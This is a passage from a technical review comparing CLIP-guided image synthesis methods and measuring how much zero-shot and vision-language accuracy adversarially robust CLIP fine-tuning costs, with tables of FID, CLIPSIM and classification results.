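Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, do not optimize the pixels directly. They write the image as a sum of components $P_r$, where each $P_r$ is a small image of $r \times r$ pixels:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

The 1 × 1 component sets one color for the whole image, the 7 × 7 component adds broad patches, and the 224 × 224 component can change single pixels. The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. All components change at the same time, following the gradient

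$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial \cos\big(\phi_i(T_j(I)), \psi_i(t)\big)}{\partial (P_1, \dots, P_{224})}$$

where $i$ runs over several CLIP models and $j$ over randomly altered copies of the image.

Fort and Whitaker used three ViT-B/32 models, one from OpenAI and two from the open-source project OpenCLIP. Each of the 100 steps used 32 copies of the image, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They generated a 336 × 336 image and kept the central 224 × 224 pixels to avoid empty borders after a shift. They optimized the image using plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2.

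The formula can produce nearly any image, because its largest component could do so by itself. With every size from 1 to 224, the components have about 11.3 million values in total, 75 times as many as the image. The method must therefore work by changing the path the optimizer takes.

Fort and Whitaker say that they lack a complete theory of why this prevents adversarial patterns, but we can derive part of the reason from the formula. Let $u$ be the sum inside the tanh, $h$ the gradient of the score with respect to $u$, and $U_r$ the matrix that enlarges component $r$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $P_r$ by $\eta\,U_r^\top h$, so the sum changes by

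$$\Delta u = \eta \sum_r U_r U_r^\top h$$

Changing the pixels directly would give $\Delta u = \eta h$. The extra factor $U_r U_r^\top$ sums the gradient over large areas and spreads the result back over them. For the 1 × 1 component, it sums all 50,176 entries of a color channel. If each entry consists of a small consistent part and independent noise, summing multiplies the consistent part by 50,176 but the noise by only $\sqrt{50{,}176} = 224$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 224 times that of a single entry. For the 7 × 7 component, where each value covers 1,024 pixels, the ratio improves by a factor of 32. Real gradient noise is not independent from pixel to pixel, but the calculation shows why coarse structure emerges earlier.

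Fort and Whitaker's ablation consists of three pictures. Optimizing the pixels directly produced an adversarial pattern. Adding the altered copies and the three models produced some structure but no coherent image. Also adding the multi-resolution sum produced a natural-looking image. The paper reports no FID, so the size of each effect is unclear.

They also show that the spectrum of a generated image falls off with frequency as it does in natural photos. Part of this match is probably built in, because a sum of components of all sizes would favor low frequencies even if the components held random values.

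Many of the published examples also depend on extra prompts. Fort and Whitaker gave "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to keep the words of the prompt from appearing in the picture, a failure that also occurs with CLIPAG. A negative weight on "multiple exposure" discouraged stacked images, and phrases such as "volumetric lighting" improved the look. Quality still varied between prompts and runs, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

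The method also works on models other than CLIP. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a language model with an attached image encoder. For each of over 100 words, they optimized an image until its activations in a chosen layer resembled the word's, then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. When they told GPT-5 the category, it recognized more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons in images made from layer 1, though guessing would give 25% for seasons. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals.

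Wybitul and colleagues concede that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 recognized. Some of the images contained written words instead of the object. One network can therefore recognize an image made with another even when a person would struggle to, and this may also be true of some of CLIPAG's drawings.

### Implicit Inversion

D'Orazio et al. posted their first version of Implicit Inversion in May 2025, a few months after Direct Ascent Synthesis, and published it at the ICLR 2026 conference. Their method represents the image by a small neural network $f_\omega$ that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color:

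$$f_\omega(i,j) = (r,g,b)$$

Researchers call this an *implicit neural representation*. Changing the picture means changing the network's weights $\omega$. The benefit comes from the network's sine-based activation functions and its initialization, which make early layers control coarse structure and later layers fine detail. As with Direct Ascent Synthesis, the benefit can't come from having too few numbers to store noise, because the network's five hidden layers of 256 units give it about 300,000 weights, roughly twice the number of values in the image.

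Before drawing anything, D'Orazio et al. compute CLIP vectors for images and captions from LAION Aesthetics, a large collection from the web. For each prompt $t$, the method then works as follows:

1. *Retrieval.* Find the caption closest to the prompt, blur its image heavily, and fit the small network to the blurred image. This is the starting point.
2. *Procrustes alignment.* Take the 256 captions closest to the prompt, together with their images. Find the rotation $R$ that best maps the caption vectors onto the image vectors, and use $R\psi(t)$ as the target instead of $\psi(t)$.
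3. *Blending.* Take the eight images whose vectors are most similar to the prompt's, and average their vectors, giving closer images more weight. Call the result $e_{\text{img}}$.
4. *Optimization.* For 400 steps, render the image, make 32 altered copies, and average their CLIP vectors into one vector $e$. Then update $\omega$ to lower

$$\big[1 - \cos(e, R\psi(t))\big] + 0.5\,\big[1 - \cos(e, e_{\text{img}})\big]$$

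During optimization, the learning rate is highest for the coarse layers at first, and the peak then moves toward the finer ones.

The Procrustes step addresses the modality gap between CLIP's text and image vectors. If the columns of $E_T$ are the caption vectors and those of $E_I$ the matching image vectors, the problem is

$$\min_R \|R E_T - E_I\|_F \quad\text{with}\quad R^\top R = I$$

The exact solution is $R = U V^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $E_I E_T^\top$. Because $R$ can only rotate or reflect, it preserves the angles between caption embeddings while moving them toward the image embeddings.

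D'Orazio et al. describe their starting point as "adversarially robust", which could suggest that the method uses a robust CLIP after all. It does not. The adversary here perturbs the weights of the small image network while that network learns to reproduce the blurred photo $x$:

$$\min_\omega \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \gamma\|\omega\|} L\big(f_{\omega+\Delta}, \text{blur}(x)\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, the picture has to stay intact under changes of up to 1% in the weights' norm. This makes the starting picture more stable when the optimizer begins to update the weights. The step doesn't involve CLIP, so CLIP's gradients stay as noisy as before.

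The method uses natural images in a way that the other two frozen methods do not. It takes its starting layout and colors from one photo, and the rotation and the blended target from others. D'Orazio et al. tested the starting photo's influence by using photos that didn't match the prompt. Starting from a blurred lake, the method still drew oranges in a bowl and a pastry shop, although the lake affected the layout and colors. Starting from a city at night with neon lights left more visible artifacts. So the prompt's content doesn't depend on the starting photo. The blended photos can influence content, but only through their CLIP vectors. The optimizer never compares the picture with the photos' pixels, so it still depends on CLIP to translate those vectors into shapes.

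### What each part contributes

D'Orazio et al. removed parts of the method and drew 1,000 MS-COCO captions with each version:

| Version | FID | CLIPSIM | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.1 | 38.8 | 7.7 |
| No coarse-to-fine schedule | 185.1 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| No weight perturbation | 121.0 | 43.0 | 7.3 |
| No schedule and no Procrustes | 111.3 | 46.4 | 9.1 |
| No schedule and no blending | 119.7 | 49.5 | 7.9 |

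Removing the coarse-to-fine schedule did by far the most damage. Fine stripes appeared in the picture almost immediately and stayed there. This agrees with Fort and Whitaker's ablation, in which the picture became coherent only with the multi-resolution sum.

The bottom two rows are hard to interpret. According to their labels, these versions also lack the schedule, yet their FIDs are far better than when only the schedule is removed. If the labels are right, also removing Procrustes alignment improved the FID from 185.1 to 111.3. The paper's discussion treats the rows as if one version lacked only Procrustes alignment and the other only blending, which is more plausible.

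The full method's FID was 107.1 in the ablation but 72.5 in the main test on 10,000 captions. FID tends to be higher with fewer images, which could explain much of the difference. But the paper also reports an FID of exactly 107.1 for a run shortened from 400 steps to 40, even though that run's CLIPSIM was 17.8 instead of 38.8. One of these entries may be a mistake, so small differences in the ablation are weak evidence.

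A separate experiment is more informative about CLIP itself. D'Orazio et al. ran a "plain" version that uses no retrieved photos, because it starts from random weights and skips Procrustes alignment and blending. Its FID on MS-COCO was 92.7, compared with 72.5 for the full method. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photos, the plain version scored 119.2 and the full method 86.4. The retrieval-based steps make the pictures more realistic, but the plain version still beat Direct Ascent Synthesis on both datasets.

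### The published comparison

D'Orazio et al. list their results next to those of the other methods that make images by following a CLIP model's gradients. Several of the numbers for robust models had already appeared in Ganz and Elad's papers.

| Method | CLIP model | FID | CLIPSIM | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | Ordinary | 140.1 | 61.4 | 4.8 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one model | Ordinary | 161.8 | 22.7 | 5.7 |
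| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three models | Ordinary | 121.6 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| Implicit Inversion | Ordinary | 72.5 | 38.6 | 9.5 |
| CLIPAG | Robust | 42.3 | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | Robust | 68.3 | 34.5 | – |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext-XXL | Robust | 23.4 | 33.5 | – |

Every robust model has a lower FID than every ordinary one. We should read this as a rough ordering, because the table mixes different kinds of measurement:

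- *Number of images.* D'Orazio et al. used 10,000 captions for their own runs, while Ganz and Elad used 30,000 for CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM. This puts the frozen methods at some disadvantage on FID.
- *Scoring model.* Ganz and Elad scored CLIP-JEM with a ViT-B/32. D'Orazio et al. do not name the CLIP that computed their CLIPSIM, so the column may contain scores from several models.
- *Architecture.* The largest CLIP-JEM is a convolutional network with 846 million parameters, whereas Implicit Inversion used a ViT-B/32. Part of the gap between 72.5 and 23.4 must come from size and architecture.

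Implicit Inversion and the small CLIP-JEM are the most comparable, since both started from OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Their FIDs of 72.5 and 68.3 are close enough that the number of images alone could account for the difference. But CLIP-JEM generated its images from uniform noise in 50 steps, without retrieved photos or altered copies. Robust training with the energy loss thus replaced nearly all the extra components that Implicit Inversion needs. It also makes generation faster. Implicit Inversion takes about 23 seconds per image on an A6000 GPU, even when the starting network is already available, while the larger ConvNext-L version of CLIP-JEM takes 2.4 seconds on an A40.

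CLIPAG can also be compared with the method of Kazemi and colleagues, because both change pixels directly and average over altered copies. CLIPAG has an FID of 42.3, and the other method has an FID of 140.1. The number of images and the pretraining data differ, but a gap of almost 100 points is hard to explain without robust training.

The table also conflicts with Fort and Whitaker's claim that the ensemble improved quality only marginally and that one model was enough. In D'Orazio et al.'s runs, going from one model to three lowered the FID by 40 points. An adversarial pattern has to work on all three models at once, so a large effect is plausible.

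Direct Ascent Synthesis also produced less varied images than Implicit Inversion. When D'Orazio et al. generated images from the same prompt repeatedly, the pixel variance between runs was 0.0060 with Direct Ascent Synthesis and about seven times higher, 0.0447, with Implicit Inversion. Images from both methods were about equally similar to the prompt.

### Why poor images can have the highest CLIPSIM

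Kazemi and colleagues' method has by far the highest CLIPSIM in the table, 61.4, but its FID is nearly twice that of Implicit Inversion. D'Orazio et al. attribute the high score to overfitting, in which the optimizer matches the text vector at the expense of a realistic picture.

Waseda and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.313 between ImageNet photos and detailed captions, which corresponds to a CLIPSIM of about 31. A score of 61.4 is about twice that, though the models may differ, so the comparison is rough. Because of the modality gap, no ordinary photo has a vector very close to a text vector, so an image with such a vector has probably left the region where photos lie.

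The ablations show the same effect on a smaller scale. Removing the weight perturbation, Procrustes alignment or blending raised CLIPSIM and worsened FID in each case. The plain version of Implicit Inversion also had a higher CLIPSIM than the full version, 46.9 against 38.6. These steps make the picture match the text less closely, but it looks better as a result.

In an extreme case, Ganz and Elad ran CLIPDraw with an ordinary CLIP and no augmentation. The drawings were unrecognizable, yet CLIP matched them to the intended prompts with high confidence. If D'Orazio et al. likewise scored Kazemi and colleagues' images with the model that had guided their generation, this would explain much of the 61.4.

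### Does robust training add knowledge or make it accessible?

Fort and Whitaker argue that discriminative models already contain most of the information needed to generate images, and that the difficulty is extracting it. On their view, adversarial training would mainly make that information reachable by plain gradient steps, so the success of robust CLIP models need not mean that the training teaches the encoder what things look like.

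The frozen methods are good evidence for this view. Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution sum favors smooth, large-scale structure but contains no information about the flag of Brazil or a volcano in Iceland. Their method produced recognizable images of both without retrieving any photos, so the information must have come from CLIP's weights. Kazemi and colleagues' pictures of actors support the same conclusion.

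The results for FARE support the same conclusion. Croce and colleagues generated images of public figures and famous paintings from text with both their FARE and TeCoA models. FARE's fine-tuning uses no text, so it is very unlikely to have taught the encoder which name belongs to which face. The ordinary CLIP must already have matched names to appearances, even though the same procedure produced mostly noise with that model.

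Wybitul and colleagues point out that in their own experiments, a recognizable image shows that the model contains the information, but a failed attempt may only mean that the optimizer did not find it. The same reasoning applies here, so the noise that an ordinary CLIP produces under plain pixel optimization is weak evidence that the model lacks visual knowledge.

If robust training only improved access, its advantage should shrink as the restrictions on the image get better. The CLIPDraw experiment by Ganz and Elad partly fits this prediction. Augmentation nearly closed the gap between the ordinary CLIP and CLIPAG in one scoring model's scores, but a clear gap remained in the other's. Croce and colleagues also got clearly better images from robust models when all models used augmentation. Either the restrictions filter the noise imperfectly or robust training does more than improve access.

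D'Orazio et al. put CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM into Implicit Inversion in place of the ordinary CLIP, but published only example pictures. FIDs and human ratings for these versions, on the same captions and with matched architectures, would show how much advantage robust training still gives when every model is used with Implicit Inversion.

The case that this further training adds knowledge to CLIP is strongest for realism. An ordinary CLIP trains on images from the web, so it isn't trained to distinguish a photo of a dog from a garish image that an optimizer made to resemble a dog. CLIP-JEM's energy loss trains the model to make this distinction, and adding that loss to adversarial training greatly improved the FID. A robust model may draw a recognizable dog because what CLIP learned in pretraining has become easier to access, but this explains the improvement in FID less convincingly.

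## How much zero-shot accuracy does robust fine-tuning cost?

In published tests, robust fine-tuning lowered CLIP's mean classification accuracy by about 2 to 28 percentage points, depending on the method and the perturbation budget. The drop also varies greatly between kinds of images. These figures come from models built for robust classification. The drop for CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM is unclear because Ganz and Elad concentrated on the pictures the models produce.

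### The original FARE evaluation

In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues compared TeCoA and FARE on the ViT-L/14 encoders that they had trained on ImageNet with a shared recipe. They tested them on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using two versions of the APGD attack with 100 steps each. All figures are percentages:

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
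|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE² | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

When trained with the same perturbation limit, FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on the 13 datasets. Doubling the limit lowered clean accuracy by about six points for each method, but raised accuracy under the 4/255 attack by 12 points for FARE and 5 for TeCoA.

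On ImageNet itself, TeCoA² was more accurate than the ordinary CLIP. TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels with the same class names that the test uses, so its ImageNet result is not zero-shot. At 2/255, the accuracy it gained from the labels exceeded the accuracy it lost by training on attacked images, and at 4/255 the two were roughly equal. FARE trains on the same photos without labels to match the original encoder's output, so there is little reason to expect it to beat the original.

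Much of TeCoA's ImageNet gain doesn't carry over even to new photos of the same classes. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) retested the released models on more datasets, including ImageNet-V2, a later test set with ImageNet's classes. TeCoA² gained 4.6 points over ordinary CLIP on ImageNet but only 0.7 on ImageNet-V2.

### Some datasets suffer far more than others

Schlarmann and colleagues' results for individual datasets show how misleading the mean can be:

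| Dataset | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 |
| Flowers (species) | 79.2 | 51.8 | 70.6 |
| Cars (makes and models) | 77.9 | 50.1 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photos) | 95.2 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Pets (breeds) | 93.2 | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 59.6 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| CalTech (common objects) | 83.3 | 80.7 | 84.8 |

EuroSAT accounts for nearly half of FARE²'s total accuracy loss. On the other 12 datasets, FARE² lost only about 3.3 points on average, and it improved slightly on two of them.

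TeCoA lost over 25 points on both flowers and cars, which fits the objection that its training loss uses only ImageNet's class names. ImageNet has few flower species and almost no specific car models. On sketches of ImageNet's classes, TeCoA² lost only about one point. But the class list can't be the whole explanation, because TeCoA² also lost 13 points on pets, and ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds.

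The results are similar on ImageNet-A, a set of photos of ImageNet classes that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 70.8% for OpenAI's ordinary CLIP to 32.5% for TeCoA² and 40.6% for FARE². They suspect that short fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to its photos. OpenAI's CLIP is also unusually good at this dataset. An ordinary CLIP of the same size from the OpenCLIP project scored only 46.5%, so part of the drop may be the loss of a strength that other CLIP models never had.

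The class list is a less likely cause of the collapse on EuroSAT, since FARE doesn't use one and did just as badly. One possible reason is that ImageNet contains hardly any satellite images, so FARE's loss does little to preserve the encoder's response to them. Another is that types of farmland differ mainly in faint colors and textures, which robust training would suppress, as it did the small but reliable input in the two-input example. Fine-tuning FARE on satellite images as well, at the same budget, would help distinguish these explanations.

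The PCAM dataset also distorts the robust means. It has two classes of medical images, and even the ordinary CLIP got only 52.0% of them right, barely better than guessing. FARE⁴ scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under both attacks, which suggests that it gives nearly every image the same answer, in which case attacks can barely change its accuracy. Without PCAM, the means under the 4/255 attack are 31.0% for FARE⁴ and 30.9% for TeCoA⁴, so FARE⁴'s small lead nearly disappears.

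For generating images from text, matching whole captions may matter more than telling car models apart. Wang and colleagues tested how often each encoder ranked the right MS-COCO photo first for a given caption. Ordinary CLIP scored 36.5%, FARE² 38.6% and TeCoA² 32.9%. At the larger training budget, FARE⁴ scored 34.2% and TeCoA⁴ 27.8%. In the reverse task, finding the caption for a photo, ordinary CLIP scored 56.4%, FARE² 53.6% and TeCoA² 40.3%. FARE at a small budget therefore seems to preserve most of CLIP's ability to match images with full captions.

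### Newer fine-tuning methods

QT-AFT, which adds detailed captions to FARE's loss, seemed at first to improve on both the clean and robust accuracy of FARE. Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 at 4/255 and tested it on 16 zero-shot datasets. QT-AFT averaged 51.6% on clean images and 25.8% under attack, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE. With class labels in place of captions, it averaged 49.7% and 23.3%. With a captioning model a quarter of the size, which tended to produce shorter captions, it averaged 50.9% and 24.7%.

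On a ViT-L/14, QT-AFT was again more accurate than FARE on clean images (57.2% against 54.5%) but slightly less accurate under attack (24.7% against 25.5%). The lower accuracy under attack is due to one dataset, PCAM, where FARE scored 48.0% with and without the attack, while QT-AFT fell from 60.7% to 28.4%. Averaged over the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT was slightly ahead under attack (24.3% against 23.5%).

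Cui and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they compared QT-AFT with FARE and their own method, TRAG. They trained and attacked the models at 2/255 and averaged over 16 datasets, one of which was ImageNet:

| Method | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, attacked | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 65.6 | 0.4 | – | – |
| TeCoA | 49.2 | 26.3 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
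| FARE | 57.1 | 29.3 | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| QT-AFT | 56.1 | 29.9 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| TRAG | 59.6 | 35.1 | 70.8 | 49.5 |

QT-AFT and FARE were nearly equal here. This test used a smaller budget than Waseda and colleagues' test, so the results don't contradict each other, but the advantage of captions evidently isn't large or reliable.

TRAG did best on both encoders. Part of its lead comes from including ImageNet in the average, because TRAG trains on ImageNet's labels and FARE doesn't. On the ViT-B/32, TRAG scored 71.2% on ImageNet and FARE scored 56.9%. Without ImageNet, the clean means are 65.8% for the ordinary CLIP, 58.8% for TRAG and 57.1% for FARE. This reduces TRAG's lead over FARE from 2.5 points to 1.7 and puts TRAG about 7 points below the ordinary model.

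Most of TRAG's gain also doesn't depend on which directions it protects. A comparison version that uses the identity matrix, and so penalizes movement equally in all directions, reached 58.7% on clean images and 34.4% under attack. TRAG's choice of directions added only 0.9 points on clean images and 0.7 under attack, so the training labels and other parts of the method must account for most of its 5.8-point lead over FARE under attack.

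Model size made a bigger difference than any of these changes. With FARE, moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised mean accuracy by 12 points on clean images and almost 16 under attack. The larger encoder was probably more accurate before fine-tuning too, so the 12-point gain doesn't show that fine-tuning reduced its accuracy less. A new method tested on a large encoder can easily look better than an old one tested on a small encoder, even when their training losses are equally good.

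The loss of accuracy also depends on the architecture. On CLIP's ResNet-101, a convolutional network, mean clean accuracy was only 31.7% with TeCoA, compared with 51.9% with FARE and 55.4% with TRAG.

A robust text encoder can reduce accuracy further. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out their rule against creating new English words, a FARE model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

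### Adversarial pretraining from scratch

Wang and colleagues avoided fine-tuning an ordinary CLIP and trained an encoder on attacked images from the start. They call the result ΔCLIP. Its data was DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion image-text pairs, with the original captions mixed equally with synthetic ones. They first trained the text encoder without attacks and then froze it. The image encoder went through three stages:

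| Stage | Image size | Training samples | PGD steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. ΔCLIP processed over 2,000 times as many training samples as FARE. Using small images and few attack steps for most of the run reduced the computation needed.

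The following table compares its accuracy with that of FARE⁴ and two ordinary ViT-L/14 models, one from OpenAI and one from OpenCLIP. The attack has a budget of 4/255:

| Dataset | OpenAI, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | FARE⁴, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | FARE⁴, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 46.5 | 23.7 | 46.1 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
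| Cars | 77.9 | 89.6 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 75.6 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 43.8 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 62.3 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 11.1 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP is far more robust than FARE⁴ on most of these datasets and more accurate on clean images. Wang and colleagues conclude that their approach gives robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The table doesn't establish this, because ΔCLIP is a larger ViT-H/14, takes larger images, and was trained on different data with an extra captioning loss. An ordinary model with the same size, data and training length would probably beat both of the ordinary models in the table. The clean accuracy lost by training on attacks is the gap between that model and ΔCLIP, but Wang and colleagues did not train such a model.

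On cars, ΔCLIP beats OpenAI's model by 14 points but OpenCLIP's by only 2, so most of the 14-point advantage may come from the training data rather than adversarial training. The data may also explain ΔCLIP's advantage over FARE⁴, which started from OpenAI's weights. The perturbation budget can't explain ΔCLIP's advantage over FARE⁴, because ΔCLIP's last stage used 8/255, twice FARE⁴'s budget, and a larger budget normally lowers clean accuracy.

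ΔCLIP was trained on web-scale data but still scored about 25 points lower on EuroSAT than either ordinary model. Under attack, its accuracy was 5.0%, below the 10% expected from guessing. These results make it less likely that fine-tuning on ImageNet's photos is the only cause of the collapse, and they support the idea that satellite classification depends on details that small perturbations can erase.

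Wang and colleagues also found a possible sign of perceptually aligned gradients. They connected ΔCLIP to a language model, trained the combined model on attacked images, and then perturbed images to try to force it to output a chosen sentence. With an attack of 16/255, some of the perturbed images seemed to contain parts of that sentence as visible writing. They show only a few examples, but the writing resembles the letters that appear in CLIPAG's images.

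### The cost inside vision-language models

Damage to the encoder also affects the captions and answers of systems such as LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with robust ones and retrained nothing else. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people, and answers by accuracy:

| Encoder | MS-COCO captions (CIDEr) | General questions (VQAv2) | Questions about written text (TextVQA) |
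|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 66.9 | 24.1 |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 71.7 | 31.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 63.2 | 20.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 68.3 | 27.6 |

FARE² lost 4% to 5% of the ordinary model's score on captions and general questions, but 14% on questions about written text. Letters are often small, so reading them may depend on the kind of detail that robust training suppresses. The robust encoders also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't there. On POPE, a test for such errors, the score fell from 84.5 with ordinary CLIP to 80.8 with FARE² and 75.9 with TeCoA².

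Malik and colleagues instead retrained LLaVA for each encoder and used images of 336 × 336 pixels throughout. One of their encoders was a ViT-L/14 from the AdvXL family, adversarially pretrained on image-text pairs and the same size as the ordinary CLIP. On two captioning datasets, the ordinary encoder averaged 100.3, the AdvXL encoder 96.1 and FARE⁴ 87.6. On four question-answering datasets, they averaged 54.6%, 51.9% and 48.5%, respectively. The AdvXL encoder was also much more robust than FARE⁴. This comparison is better than the one with ΔCLIP because the encoders are the same size, but the amount and kind of training data still differ.

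The same experiments give more direct evidence that fine-tuning on ImageNet harms the encoder. LLaVA was tested with the larger AdvXL encoder, a ViT-H/14, from before and after a final stage of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its accuracy on TextVQA fell from 42.3% with the earlier version to 21.0% with the later one. Its caption score on MS-COCO fell from 122.7 to 106.3, and its robustness also declined. ImageNet labels rarely depend on reading, so training on them does little to preserve the encoder's ability to represent text.

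Image size can also distort these comparisons. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA scored 42.7% on TextVQA with ΔCLIP and 37.0% with an ordinary CLIP, but the ordinary encoder received smaller images. In another test, both encoders used 336 × 336 pixels, and the ordinary one scored slightly higher, at 46.1% against 45.1%.

### What CLIPAG's small budget might cost

The CLIPAG paper reports no zero-shot classification accuracy, with or without an attack, and neither does the main text of the CLIP-JEM paper. The comparisons of FARE, QT-AFT, TRAG and ΔCLIP described above include neither model. Researchers working on robust classification and those working on drawing with CLIP seem to have had little contact. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that TeCoA and FARE were the only earlier attempts they knew of to make CLIP robust, although CLIPAG had appeared in 2023.

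Ganz and Elad hypothesize that a small budget can align the gradients with less harm to the model. For this to hold, a small budget must reduce accuracy by less than a larger one does and still make the gradients recognizable.

There is good evidence that a smaller budget costs less. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 encoders at four budgets and measured their mean clean accuracy on the same 16 datasets, where the ordinary CLIP scored 65.6%:

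| Budget | TeCoA | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
| 2/255 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 59.6 |
| 3/255 | 42.9 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| 4/255 | 37.5 | 47.7 | 54.6 |

By the conversion described earlier, CLIPAG's $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 is closest to the top row. At 1/255, FARE lost 3.7 points of accuracy and TRAG lost 1.9. FARE then lost another four to five points with each further step of 1/255. There is no obvious threshold below which FARE gains robustness without losing accuracy, but it loses much less at the smallest budget than at the 4/255 that Croce and colleagues used for their text inversions.

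TeCoA, by contrast, lost the most accuracy, 9.3 points, at the first step in attack budget. This is probably because TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels, which would change the encoder even with a budget of zero. FARE would leave the encoder unchanged at that budget, since its loss is already zero for the original encoder. CLIPAG is more like TeCoA because it trains on captions whether or not there is an attack, so a small budget doesn't guarantee a small drop in accuracy.

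CLIPAG's more varied training text might reduce the drop in accuracy. Cui and colleagues partially tested this by fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 at 2/255 on CC3M, one of the caption datasets that CLIPAG also uses, and measuring accuracy on the 16 classification datasets. TeCoA averaged 50.9%, AdvFLYP 57.0%, FARE 59.4% and TRAG 61.8%. With captions in place of class names, TeCoA's loss is essentially the same as CLIPAG's. TeCoA trained on CC3M did no better than TeCoA trained on ImageNet, which averaged 53.4% with the same encoder, although that average includes ImageNet itself, which raises it. AdvFLYP, which penalizes moving away from the original model, scored six points higher than TeCoA on CC3M.

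These results suggest that CLIPAG lost more accuracy than a FARE model with a similar budget would have. A drop of 4 to 10 points is a reasonable guess, based on FARE and TeCoA at 1/255. But CLIPAG was trained with very large batches and about ten times as many pairs as CC3M contains, either of which could have made the drop smaller.

CLIP-JEM's drop in zero-shot accuracy is even harder to estimate. Its $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 corresponds to about 2/255, where the drops in the table are considerably larger. But its energy loss also trains the encoder to match unperturbed photos with their captions, which could help preserve clean accuracy. CLIP-JEM's lower similarity scores for edited photos can't be used to estimate the drop, because classification depends only on which text scores highest.

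The other half of the hypothesis, that a small budget is enough for recognizable gradients, has less support because Ganz and Elad did not vary the budget alone. Cui and colleagues' FARE models at 1/255 to 4/255 would be well suited to test this, since their accuracies are already known. If the gradients were as clear at 1/255 as at 4/255, the smaller budget would preserve about 14 more points of accuracy.

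Zero-shot accuracy is a poor guide to how clear the gradients are. TeCoA usually loses more of it than FARE, yet it reconstructed photos slightly better. People who only want to draw can keep an ordinary CLIP for classification and use the robust one for its gradients. The lost accuracy would still matter to them if it meant that the robust encoder could no longer distinguish some concepts. For example, a model that confuses types of farmland or car may draw them alike. One could test this by comparing the model's accuracy on each class with how well people recognize its drawings of that class.
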